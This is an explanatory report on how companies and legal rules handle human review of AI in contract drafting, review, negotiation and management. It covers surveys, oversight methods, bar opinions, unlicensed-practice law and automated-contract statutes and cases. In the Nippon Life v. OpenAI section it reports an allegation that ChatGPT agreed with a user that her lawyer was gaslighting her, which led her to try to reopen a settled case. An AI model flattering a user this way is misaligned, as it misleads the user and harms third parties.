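# Human review of AI in customer-facing and back-office contract work

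## AI in contract work and the kinds of human review

Contract work means drafting, checking, negotiating, signing and managing an organisation's agreements with outside parties, mostly customers and suppliers. In a large company, legal staff (in-house lawyers and the paralegals and contract managers who work under them) do much of this work. Since about 2023, these teams have used generative AI, software that produces and analyses text, for parts of the job. Some companies also let self-service users, employees outside the legal team, get a contract or a legal answer from an AI tool without asking a lawyer. The tools make mistakes, so companies have to decide which results a person should check and who should check them.

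Estimates of how common AI is in contract work depend on what the surveys count. FTI Consulting's *AI Adoption in Corporate Legal Departments Doubles* (2026) found that 87% of general counsel (heads of company legal departments) used generative AI, up from 44% a year earlier. The survey, conducted in 2025, covered large companies, and 63% of respondents used AI, or were trying it, to identify contract clauses. Artificial Lawyer's *Inhouse AI?* (2026) reported on a survey by the contracting association WorldCC and the software vendor Sirion, in which 16% had AI or machine learning among their contract tools. That survey had 170 respondents, according to City AM's *New Sirion and WorldCC Research Reveals Most Enterprises Still Lack a Trusted Contract System of Record*. A lawyer who pastes a clause into a chatbot would count in the first survey but probably not in the second. A third survey,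 by the vendor LegalOn, is consistent with this. Artificial Lawyer's *Inhouse Embraces AI…And Does Little With It* (2026) reported that 92% of teams in that survey used AI, but 54.9% were still experimenting and only two respondents, or 2%, used it from the first request through to the signed contract, the fully automated process that vendors sell.

### From request to renewal

A contract begins with a request, which for years staff emailed to a lawyer. *The modernisation of the in-house legal function* (Thomas, 2026) draws on interviews with in-house lawyers who are replacing the inbox with a "front door", where staff first help themselves and only then join a queue for legal advice. Software sorts the requests by type, value and complexity, and sends those above a threshold to a lawyer.

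In drafting, the next stage, AI fills in a template or writes a first draft from earlier contracts. Harvey, a vendor of AI for lawyers, recommends that a person choose the precedent and decide the final wording. At a company with one approved template, that person has little left to choose.

When the other side sends its own form, the organisation reviews a contract instead of drafting one. It checks the contract against a playbook, a set of written rules on which terms it prefers, which it accepts and which need approval. With Anthropic's *Legal*, an add-on for the Claude models, a team writes its playbook into a settings file. The tool then marks each clause green, yellow or red and proposes a redline, a marked-up copy showing the changes. It also sorts incoming non-disclosure agreements into standard approval, counsel review and full review. According to Anthropic's *Claude for the legal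 industry*, redlining now takes the company's own lawyers minutes instead of hours, but this is a vendor's account of its own product and gives no count of errors. Fewer companies use AI to propose wording than to look for problems. Icertis, which sells contract software, found that 44% of respondents used AI for contract review and 20% for redlining.

A few companies let AI negotiate individual deals with no employee involved. Walmart uses it to agree replenishment terms with suppliers of low-margin, frequently bought goods, without an employee approving each agreement, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* from MIT's logistics research centre (CTL). The software works within limits that people set beforehand. The chipmaker AMD has a tool that marks up NDAs on its own, whereas Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom used semi-autonomous systems for maintenance and operations contracts.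 How much authority companies should give AI is unsettled, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (July 2026).

Most vendors still want a person to approve and sign contracts. Harvey, for example, uses AI to send the right version to the right approver, who then signs off. Dynamic Business' *Tech Tuesday* (2026), a buyer's guide to 49 tools, reports that some platforms now approve compliant agreements without human involvement. In June 2026 two companies, ClawBank and Shodai, announced that their AI agents had negotiated, signed and carried out a contract without human intervention, though one publicised deal is little evidence of ordinary practice. iProfesional's *Por primera vez, agentes de IA negociaron y firmaron un contrato* (2026) reported the deal and included specialists' warnings about the legal framework.

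After a contract is signed and stored, AI turns its text into data. OpenAI (2025) described its own system for this. Its finance team had gone from handling hundreds of contracts a month to more than a thousand in under six months, with one new hire. Software now takes in PDFs, scans and phone photos with handwritten edits, extracts start dates, billing terms and renewal clauses overnight, and marks unusual terms with its reasons. Finance staff check the results in the morning. Microsoft's *Contract Analysis Tool* does similar preparation for an accounting team that reviews over 4,300 contract amendments a year. The last stage is renewal. PYMNTS's *Docusign’s AI Reads Signed Contracts to Find Missed Savings* (2026) reported in December that Docusign's AI searches signed supplier agreements for discounts, credits and renewals that a company might otherwise miss. In Harvey's scheme, a person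 still decides whether to renew.

### Who receives the output and who checks it

Discussions of AI in contracting tend to conflate where the output goes with who checks it. In a customer-facing process, the output reaches or binds a customer, supplier or other outside party; in a back-office process, colleagues use it inside the organisation. Either legal staff or the self-service user may check it. Self-service work is not always internal or harmless, and a lawyer does not always see what goes to outside parties.

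Three jobs show why that assumption fails. In the first, a salesperson needs a standard NDA before showing a product to a prospective customer, gets one from an AI tool and sends it. In the second, a customer insists on its own contract form. The form caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, which is ordinary, but a sentence in a schedule removes the cap for any loss of data. In the third, a company wants to extract the renewal dates from 5,000 stored contracts so that it can cancel the ones it no longer needs.

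| | Output reaches an outside party (customer-facing) | Output stays inside (back-office) |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal staff check it** | A lawyer checks the AI's redline of the customer's own form | A lawyer approves the AI's advice on an employee's request to join a nonprofit board |
| **A self-service user checks it** | A salesperson checks the AI's standard NDA and sends it to a prospect | Finance staff check the renewal dates that AI extracted from 5,000 contracts |

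The NDA is in the lower left because it is both self-service and customer-facing. Nobody with legal training sees it, and it binds the company as soon as both sides sign. The entry in the upper right comes from Anthropic, where employees fill in a form about an outside activity and lawyers receive a recommendation to approve or reject it. This work stays inside the company, and a lawyer makes the decision.

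A job can also have two checkers. Anthropic's marketing staff run their drafts through a tool that flags problems such as overstated claims, fix what they can, and then submit the text to a lawyer, who still reads every blog post. Turnaround fell from two or three days to 24 hours.

How long an AI error stays easy to correct depends on where the output goes. A company can correct a wrong entry in its own database until somebody acts on it, but it usually needs the other side's agreement to change a wrong term in a signed contract. Even in the back office, the time to correct an error can run out. WorldCC's *AI in contracting 2026* (2026) calls summaries and data extraction "safe space" activities, but a wrong renewal date is safe only until the deadline for cancelling has passed. After that, the company may owe another year's fees.

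### Five forms of oversight

Human judgement can enter at five points. They differ in when the person acts and in how many contracts the person sees.

The earliest human review happens when a lawyer writes the playbook. The lawyer might write that confidentiality should last two years, that three is acceptable and that anything longer needs approval. That decision then applies to every later NDA, including the ones no lawyer will open. A playbook can stop any deviation its author foresaw, but not a harmful term that no rule covers or a tool that misapplies a good rule. A bad rule also affects every contract it is applied to. Stacey Quaye, head of product legal at the financial technology company Tipalti, told Thomas that with an outdated playbook "you've just industrialised the wrong answer". Many companies have no rules in a form that software could apply. Only 13% of respondents in the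 WorldCC and Sirion survey had digitised playbooks, Artificial Lawyer reported.

Review of every output means that a person checks each AI result before anyone uses it. Anthropic asks that licensed attorneys review everything its legal add-on produces, and lawyers have a professional duty to verify such work in any case. Reviewers can catch visible errors while the contract is still a draft, but how likely they are to do so depends on their working conditions. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, explains that acceptance becomes routine if a reviewer must justify disagreeing with the system more fully than agreeing with it. The checklist concerns automated decisions about individuals, but a contract manager with sixty redlines to clear before the end of the quarter is in much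 the same position. The result is over-reliance, in which people accept wrong output that they could have rejected. Counting how often reviewers overrule the tool is not enough to detect this, because a low count is consistent with both an excellent tool and an inattentive reviewer. Reviewing every output also takes more time as the number of contracts grows.

Review by exception reduces the reviewers' work because a person sees only the cases that a rule, a risk score or the user passes on. The condition for passing a case on is called the escalation rule. This works well for risks that are easy to detect, such as a contract above a certain value, but it doesn't catch errors in cases that are not passed on. Thomas adds that responsibility can be unclear, since the lawyers may feel that they followed the system, while the business takes the tool's clearance to mean that the legal team approved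 the contract.

Vendors' descriptions blur these two forms of review. A public copy of Anthropic's code repository for legal agents presents every output as a draft for attorney review, but it also offers NDA triage "so only the hard ones hit a lawyer's desk". Both descriptions cannot be true of the same green-flagged NDA. Either a lawyer reads it and the triage saves only part of the lawyer's time, or no lawyer reads it and the playbook provides the only legal judgement.

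In a sample audit, a person checks a random share of the results to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose a checker draws 200 of the 5,000 renewal dates, compares them with the contracts and finds six wrong. The estimated error rate is 3%, or about 150 wrong dates in the full set, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%. Correcting those six leaves around 144 wrong dates, and the checker can't tell from the sample which contracts they are in. Even when a checker finds no errors in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which for 200 cases is 1.5%, or 75 contracts in the full set. An audit can therefore help decide whether a tool needs closer supervision, but it does little to protect any particular contract.

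Reviewing a sample of the AI's work suits some jobs better than others. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on AI in court filings, Williams (2026) contrasts sorting a fixed set of documents, where the total is known, with generating text. A generated document "is a particular writing, not a sample from a space of writings", so a verdict on one does not carry over to the next. That seems too strict for standard contracts, since a thousand NDAs from one template are alike enough for an auditor to count the bad ones. The objection is much stronger for customers' own forms, because each form raises its own questions.

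The last chance to correct a mistake comes after signature. One agent in the Anthropic repository reviews newly signed agreements every week, lists departures from the playbook and prompts the lawyer to record the reasons. Another proposes changes to the playbook when signed agreements repeatedly depart from it on the same clause. These reviews help with future contracts, but to correct one already signed, the company usually needs the other side's consent to an amendment, and the other side may refuse if the mistake benefits it.

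### Errors of commission and omission

Williams divides the errors in AI-assisted court documents into two kinds, which also apply to contracts. An error of commission is something wrong that appears in the output. For example, the AI might draft the salesperson's NDA with a confidentiality period of ten years instead of the template's two. Anyone who compares the draft with the template will find the error.

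An error of omission is something missing from the output that should be there. In the example of the customer's form, the AI marks the liability cap green, correctly describes the eight other clauses it flags, and leaves out the sentence in the schedule that lifts the cap for loss of data. A reviewer cannot find this gap by reading the report more carefully, because nothing in the report is false or points to the missing sentence. Williams argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do.

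Contract reviewers can find omissions somewhat more easily than the litigators Williams has in mind. A precedent missing from a court brief could be anywhere in the case law, but a reviewer can find a clause missing from a contract review by reading a single document, the contract itself. Doing so takes most of the time that the AI had saved.

A company can catch some of the tool's omissions by requiring it to report on a fixed list of topics, including those where it found nothing. If the tool misses an exception to the liability cap, its report will then contain a false statement, "Exceptions to the liability cap: none", which a reviewer can check by searching the contract for "liability". Counting helps in the back office. If the tool returns 4,960 renewal dates from 5,000 contracts, 40 contracts need a look. But a count will not reveal that a later amendment changed a date, and a list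 covers only the topics someone thought to include, so unusual clauses are the most likely to be missing from it.

Review by exception is the kind of review most vulnerable to omissions. If the escalation rule depends on the AI's own flags, a tool that misses the sentence in the schedule also clears the contract, and no lawyer receives it. The mistake is then an escaped error, meaning one still in the work when the company uses it. Self-service has a related weakness. A salesperson can notice that an NDA names the wrong company or runs for ten years, but will notice that it lacks the usual exception for information the recipient already had only if they know the exception belongs there.

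## Professional rules on lawyers' review of AI work and on self-service by colleagues

Professional rules govern how carefully a lawyer must check an AI redline, but no comparable rules apply to a salesperson who checks an AI-drafted NDA. Each US state makes its own rules for lawyers, and nearly all follow the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template from the American Bar Association (ABA). The ABA's ethics committee also publishes opinions on how to interpret the Model Rules in new situations. These opinions carry weight but do not bind lawyers, as Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* points out about the one on generative AI.

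### What Opinion 512 asks of lawyers

The committee issued that opinion, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. It based the duty to check AI output on Rule 1.1, which requires lawyers to be competent. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task.

The committee's main example is a lawyer who wants an AI tool to review and summarise a large number of long contracts. If the lawyer first reads a smaller subset, compares those contracts with the tool's summaries and finds the summaries accurate, the lawyer does not necessarily have to read the whole set. The committee would also accept lighter review of tools built for legal work or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, particularly where past use gives the lawyer "a reasonable basis for relying on its results".

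Lawyers may not leave other tasks, which call for professional judgement, to the tool alone. The committee named giving legal advice to clients and negotiating clients' claims. A lawyer can start from an AI draft or analysis but must apply their own judgement to it, and remains fully responsible for the work whatever level of review they chose.

Extracting renewal dates from 5,000 stored contracts is close to the committee's example, so a lawyer who has tested the tool properly does not need to open every contract. Accepting unlimited liability for lost data in a customer's own form plainly requires judgement. The standard NDA is harder to classify. If lawyers wrote the template and the playbook, they arguably exercised their judgement in advance and the tool only applies it. But someone still has to decide whether an unfamiliar clause departs from the playbook, which can also be a legal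 question. Opinion 512 does not address playbooks.

It is also unclear how far the limit on negotiation extends. The word "claims" suggests disputes, and a company's buyers usually settle price and delivery without a lawyer. Using software to agree replenishment terms with Walmart's suppliers is probably buyers' work, but using it to trade a liability cap for a longer contract is closer to lawyers' work.

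National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) attacks the opinion's treatment of past experience because vendors change their models all the time, so a tool that worked last week may not work today. The committee itself called the technology "a rapidly moving target" and cited a Stanford study in which leading legal research tools gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. The article criticizes the contract example less strongly, calling it incomplete because the committee did not consider whether the tested subset was representative, how serious a missed clause would be, or whether the vendor might change the model or a setting between the test and actual use. The article would allow such tests to support a first pass or limited triage if they are recent and use the same tool, workflow and documents as the real job.

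The objection about experience is stronger. A lawyer who has used a tool for a year without comparing its summaries with the contracts does not know how many clauses it missed.

### Later opinions and California's statute

Opinion 512 still appears to be the ABA's position. Walter (2026), in *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw*, cited it in September 2026 alongside opinions from Florida, Texas, North Carolina and Oregon. Walter complained that nearly all this guidance is written for firms with committees and IT departments, which solo lawyers lack. Mississippi's Opinion 267 repeats the ABA's sentence on lighter review word for word. NetForLawyers (2026), which keeps a list of state guidance, identifies a common theme that lawyers must verify all AI output. Taken literally, that is stricter than the ABA's contract example, but a one-line summary of many opinions is weak evidence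 that any particular state has rejected sampling.

California has gone further and passed a statute, Senate Bill 574. The governor signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), which gives the text, an attorney "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". An attorney who uses AI as an aid must take reasonable steps to verify its output and to correct errors in any material the attorney uses. These duties apply to contracts as well as court papers. The stricter duty to verify every citation personally applies only to papers filed in court.

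The law firm Holland & Knight reads the ban on delegation narrowly. In its view, AI may still help with research, drafting and evaluating documents while the attorney remains responsible for the judgement behind them (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*). "Reasonable steps" would probably also allow the ABA's sampling method, but the statute does not mention sampling, and courts have not yet applied the statute.

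Bar associations are now addressing AI agents, systems that take actions as well as produce text. According to the Daily Journal, the State Bar of California has updated its guidance to cover agents and proposed changes to the official comments on its rules, but not to the rules themselves. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, include separate guidelines on verifying AI-assisted work, supervising automated systems and using AI that has authority to act. One stated aim, quoted in Katz (2026), *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*, is to "ensure that legal decisions are in human hands". In August, Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reported that a New York City Bar committee had called for national provisions on AI in the Model Rules.

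### When the business team goes around the lawyers

Rule 5.1 of the Model Rules makes lawyers responsible for supervising other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 makes them responsible for supervising nonlawyers who are employed by, retained by or associated with them. The Model Rules count a company's legal department as a law firm, so a general counsel has much the same duties towards the department's members as a managing partner has towards a firm's members.

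Under both rules, managers must make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that keep people's conduct in line with lawyers' obligations, and direct supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that the people under them comply. A lawyer also becomes responsible for someone else's misconduct by ordering it, knowingly ratifying it, or, as a manager or supervisor, learning of it in time to limit the damage and failing to act. Opinion 512 applies these rules to AI by requiring a clear policy on permitted uses and training for the people who use the tools. If a contract manager in the legal department sends out a bad AI redline, the general counsel has not necessarily broken a rule, because the duty is to make reasonable efforts, and even a careful department will miss some errors.

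Sales and procurement staff raise a separate question because they do not work for the legal department. *GenAI and the In-house Counsel's Duty of Supervision*, published in the Association of Corporate Counsel's ACC Docket, asks whether in-house lawyers breach Rules 5.3 and 5.4 and put their licences at risk if a business team circumvents them and uses an AI legal assistant to draft and negotiate a contract. It says lawyers must supervise business units' use and misuse of AI legal tools, but it does not answer the question or cite any disciplinary decision on it.

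The wording of Rule 5.3 favours the lawyers, because a salesperson works for the company, which is the lawyer's client. Lawyers advise clients but do not supervise them, and business teams were signing contracts without legal advice long before AI. Rule 5.4 adds little. The relevant part forbids lawyers to let whoever employs or pays them direct their professional judgement, and a lawyer who never saw a contract made no judgement about it. ACC Docket inaccurately describes the rule as forbidding lawyers to substitute a nonlawyer's judgement for their own.

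The case for a breach depends on what the legal team did beforehand. If the team chose the tool, wrote the playbook and told sales to use both, the salesperson is following a process that lawyers designed, and the tool is applying their advice. That makes it easier to argue that the salesperson is "associated with" the lawyers under Rule 5.3, and that the rule requires the lawyers to maintain the playbook, train its users and respond to reported errors.

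Rule 1.13 also requires lawyers to act in the company's interest, usually by reporting to someone more senior, when they learn that an employee is breaking the law, or a legal obligation to the company, in a way likely to cause it substantial injury. Most unauthorised NDAs would not meet that test, but it might be met if a sales team has been accepting unlimited liability against company rules.

A lawyer whom the business team bypassed has probably not breached Rule 5.3. The risk increases as lawyers become more involved in self-service, so a general counsel who builds a supervised tool takes on more responsibility than one who leaves colleagues to use public chatbots. It is unsettled how much involvement is needed before Rule 5.3 applies to staff outside the legal department, and whether a playbook and a training session would then count as reasonable efforts. ACC Docket recommends written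 policies, workflows that name who decides, and limits on who can use software that can do legal research and writing independently.

### Practising law without a licence

US states also prohibit people without a licence from practising law. Stacey Marz of the Alaska court system says in *How AI-powered access to justice is impacting unauthorized practice of law regulations* (Butler, 2026) that there is no uniform definition of practising law. Marz describes legal advice as applying the law to a particular client's circumstances and then recommending what to do. Another contributor, the legal editor Cathy Cunningham, adds that the ban concerns legal work done on behalf of another person.

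That last condition usually protects a company's own staff. In *King v. First Capital Financial Services* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court allowed lenders' unlicensed employees to prepare mortgage documents because the lender was a party to the mortgage and so was acting for itself. By the same reasoning, a salesperson may prepare the company's NDA, with or without AI. This reasoning does not cover a salesperson who tells the customer what an indemnity clause would mean for the customer's business and recommends signing, because the salesperson is then advising someone else. States differ on borderline cases, but these bans do not generally require a lawyer to check a company's self-service contracts.

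The professional rules don't prevent lawyers from writing playbooks either. Rule 5.5 forbids lawyers from helping others practise law unlawfully, but the ABA's comments on it allow lawyers to instruct nonlawyers whose jobs require some legal knowledge, such as claims adjusters and employees of commercial institutions.

Clients who use a chatbot on their own contracts are also acting for themselves, but whoever supplies the chatbot may have a legal problem. Opinion 512 forbids a law firm from offering clients a tool that gives legal advice if no lawyer reads the answers. The opinion does not apply to a software company that offers a similar tool, so the main legal question for the company is whether it is practising law without a licence.

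In 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in leases, employment agreements and wills, amounted to unlicensed practice of law. The state legislature quickly exempted software that clearly warns users it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court then set the ruling aside. Not all other states have adopted a similar exemption. A chatbot that recommends which form to use also does much more than a program that fills one in.

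The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois in March 2026 over court filings prepared with ChatGPT's help. The dispute began with a contract that settled a disability claim. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* summarises the complaint, which says that Graciela Dela Torre settled with Nippon in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen the case. Her lawyer replied that the settlement ruled this out, and she uploaded the reply to ChatGPT and asked if it was gaslighting. According to Nippon, ChatGPT agreed that it was, and she dismissed the lawyer and used the chatbot to help prepare 21 motions and then a new lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) reports that Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, abuse of process and practising law without a licence.

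OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. According to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026), OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a person and uses no legal knowledge or skill, and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool. Nippon answers that it is suing OpenAI, which is responsible for its product whether or not the product is a person.

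Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, gives two reasons to doubt that OpenAI's argument settles the issue. First, the exemption for people who represent themselves does not cover friends who advise them, so an unlicensed friend who gave the same advice would have broken the law. Second, a 1917 Illinois statute bars corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish considers this statute the obvious fit, but Nippon relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals. The case was still pending on October 9, 2026.

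If the court rules for OpenAI because Dela Torre was representing herself, the decision would help vendors of contract software, whose users also mostly act for themselves. A ruling that ChatGPT is not a person would help them less, because it would leave the 1917 statute untested. If Nippon wins, vendors may start to insist that a licensed lawyer take part. OpenAI's usage policies already formally require this for legal advice, the ABA Journal noted, citing Law360.

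States could settle the matter without waiting for the courts. Butler sets out three proposals: permit AI legal tools that meet set requirements, test them in a supervised trial (a "regulatory sandbox"), or limit the bans to human conduct. Utah already runs a sandbox. Nathanael Player, who directs the Utah courts' self-help centre, says its standard is whether a service is better than the "absolute nothing" people have now. That standard makes sense for a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer, but it is a poor test for a company with a legal department, where the alternative to an AI-drafted NDA may be a lawyer's draft two days later.

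### Client approval and solicitor checks at Garfield.Law

England and Wales restrict far less legal work. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, only authorised people may carry out six "reserved" activities, which include conducting litigation and preparing certain documents about land. Drafting an ordinary sales contract or NDA is not reserved, so no lawyer is needed when a business team does it with AI or when a software company sells the tool to outside clients. Solicitors remain accountable for their own work and, under their code of conduct, for what they do through people they supervise. It would be hard to describe colleagues who bypassed them as people they supervise.

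Garfield.Law uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. It needed authorisation because it conducts litigation. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced the authorisation in May 2025 and called Garfield the first law firm of its kind to provide services through AI. Although this is court work rather than contracting, it shows what a regulator wanted to see before it let an AI system deal directly with clients.

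According to the SRA's announcement, the system may not take a step until the client has approved it. It may not suggest case law, an area where the SRA considered the risk of invented material high. The firm had to satisfy the SRA that it had procedures to check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

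Client approval is a check by a self-service user, and it can catch only some errors. The owner of a plumbing business knows who owes the money, how much and since when, probably better than any solicitor would, but may not know that the debt is too old to sue over or that the contract was with a different company in the customer's group. The solicitors have to find those errors. Philip Young, one of the founders, said at the launch that the firm was checking every output and planned to move to checking a sample.

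The move to sampling is understandable, because Garfield's prices began at £2 for a reminder letter, which does not pay for much of a solicitor's time. The SRA's announcement did not give a sample size or the error rate at which sampling would be justified. The solicitors remain accountable with or without sampling, and they have to decide when the system is good enough.

### Careful review without error rates

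Part 161 of New York's court rules, in force since June 1, 2026, allows lawyers to use AI for court papers and does not require them to disclose it, according to the New York Unified Court System's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026). Judges may adopt a model rule included in Part 161, which requires anyone filing a paper to "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. The filer's signature certifies that the review took place. In an October guide, the courts tell lawyers to verify every citation and document the check, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026).

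None of this applies to contracts, but Williams uses it to examine a problem that contract lawyers share. To judge how much checking is enough, a lawyer needs to know how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Williams reviewed New York's court rules, bar reports, ethics guidance and training materials and found that they call for checking but don't provide these figures. Trainers tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate. A bar report advises legal aid organisations to establish their own figures. In the version of its guidelines that Williams read, the state bar's AI committee acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks were not available.

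Williams argues that legal institutions substitute procedure for the missing evidence of AI tools' accuracy. They require policies, training, checklists and signatures, which are easy to audit. A lawyer can comply with all of these and still not know whether the tool misses one clause in a hundred or one in five. Much of ACC Docket's advice to in-house lawyers has the same weakness. A workflow that names an approver records who was responsible for a contract but doesn't help that person decide how closely to read it.

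This criticism applies less to Opinion 512's contract example than to most of the guidance. The lawyer in the example produces evidence by counting the tool's errors on the specific task. Because the lawyer reads the actual contracts, the test can also reveal what the tool left out. Williams objects that such tests are usually small and unrecorded, and that lawyers run them on whatever documents they have available. A lawyer who has tested a tool on short documents may then trust it with long ones, where it performs worse.

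The strength of this argument depends on the job. Williams accepts that the legal system has good evidence in one area, eDiscovery, where software searches large sets of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. The set is fixed, people can establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and the standard is a rate, so some errors are acceptable. Extracting 5,000 renewal dates has all these features if the company can tolerate a few wrong dates. The company can test the tool on a random sample of its own contracts without waiting for a published benchmark.

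Contract summaries for an acquisition are a more doubtful case. The set of contracts is fixed and a lawyer can check a sample, but a buyer may be unable to tolerate any error in certain clauses. Even if 99% of the summaries were right, one missed clause that lets the largest customer leave when ownership changes could alter the price of the deal.

Even for suitable jobs, the ABA's example is hard to apply because the committee did not give a sample size, require random selection or explain how accurate the summaries must be. A lawyer who checked 20 summaries and found no mistakes could claim to have followed the example, but that result is consistent with an error rate as high as 14%. The number of error-free samples needed to justify less review depends on the costs of an error and of a check. Williams concludes that a lawyer who cannot run a test must verify everything or accept a risk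 of unknown size.

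## Law on AI that deals with customers and other outside parties

A lawyer who fails to check an AI draft may breach a professional duty, but the resulting contract is usually still valid. If a company's software sends an offer and a customer accepts it, the company generally has a contract, even if no employee read the offer first. Some laws on personal data and AI do require a person to be involved, but they mostly protect individuals, such as loan or job applicants, so they rarely apply to contracts between companies.

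### Contracts that no person has read

The main US rules come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 template for state legislatures by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. The federal E-SIGN Act contains a similar rule on automated contracts.

UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that can start an action or answer a message without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, as when someone orders a book from a website.

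Contract law normally requires both sides to show an intention to make a deal, but software cannot have intentions. The drafters explain in their official comments that the intention comes from the people who program and use the machine. They treat the program as its user's tool. If a company's computer orders new stock whenever supplies run low, the order is the company's own act under section 9.

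The definition of "electronic agent" in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) was written for programs that follow preset instructions. Its drafters also foresaw software that could learn and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. An AI agent that negotiates replenishment terms with Walmart's suppliers therefore probably qualifies, even if it writes its own messages. UETA applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from their conduct.

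Most self-service contracts don't depend on section 14. When a salesperson reads and signs an AI-drafted NDA, a person has made the contract in the ordinary way. If the salesperson had authority to sign, or reasonably appeared to, the company usually can't escape the contract by showing that the salesperson skimmed the draft or that no lawyer saw it.

### Mistakes by customers and by software

Section 10 of UETA treats a customer's mistake more generously than a mistake by the company's software. Suppose a buyer types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering from a supplier's electronic agent. The buyer can cancel if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, provided the buyer notifies the supplier promptly, follows reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and has not used or benefited from them. The supplier's terms cannot remove this right.

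If a supplier adds a confirmation screen, the customer's right to cancel no longer applies. UETA thus gives suppliers a reason to let customers check their orders, but no similar reason to have an employee check them.

If the supplier's software makes the mistake, the supplier has no such right to cancel. The drafters left these cases to the general law of mistake unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of US case law that the drafters cite, a party can sometimes cancel because of its own serious mistake. That party must not have borne the risk of the mistake, and it must usually show that the other side had reason to know of the error. A court could also release the party if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

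A buyer has reason to know that something went wrong when offered a $10,000 machine for $10, but not when given a 12% discount that exceeds the 10% allowed in the supplier's playbook. The buyer also has no reason to suspect a mistake when an AI tool accepts unlimited liability for lost data, since some suppliers agree to that deliberately. Courts will therefore often not undo the mistakes that a reviewer is most likely to overlook.

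The position changes if two companies agree to confirm each order by return message. If only the supplier does so, it can cancel an erroneous order that the buyer's confirmation would have exposed. The procedure can be fully automated, so even then a company does not need a human reviewer.

### The UN model law

The United Nations commission on trade law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and has published it with a guide for legislatures (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has legal force only in countries that have enacted it. The law expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can give different outputs for the same input, as language models often do.

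Under Article 5, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it. Other laws or an agreement between the parties can still require human involvement.

Article 7 determines who a system's action is attributed to. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding this. Otherwise, the action is attributed to whoever used the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A company that licenses a negotiating tool would normally be responsible for the tool's offers, though it might have a claim against the vendor.

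Countries can add an optional safeguard, Article 8. It stops a party from relying on an action by the other side's automated system if the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action and the relying party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The parties can contract out of this rule, and companies may prefer to write their own. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard clauses for that purpose. The European Law Institute had not adopted the May 2026 draft when it was circulated.

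### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how hard it can be to undo an automated contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the orders that kept trading active on it. On April 13, 2017, it changed several passwords but failed to update its order program to match, and the program stopped placing new orders. By April 19, few offers to sell ether for bitcoin remained. The exchange's software calculated from this depleted market that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

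The seller was B2C2, a trading company that also used software. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when Quoine's exchange supplied too little data. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309.25 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin. At the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, they would have cost about 12.4 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

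Quoine's terms described a completed order as "irreversible", and the court found no term that allowed Quoine to cancel one. Quoine also argued that the two customers had bought by mistake. The majority replied that the customers were mistaken about whether the exchange was working properly, not about a term of the contracts. Both sides' programs had produced the price exactly as their programmers designed them to.

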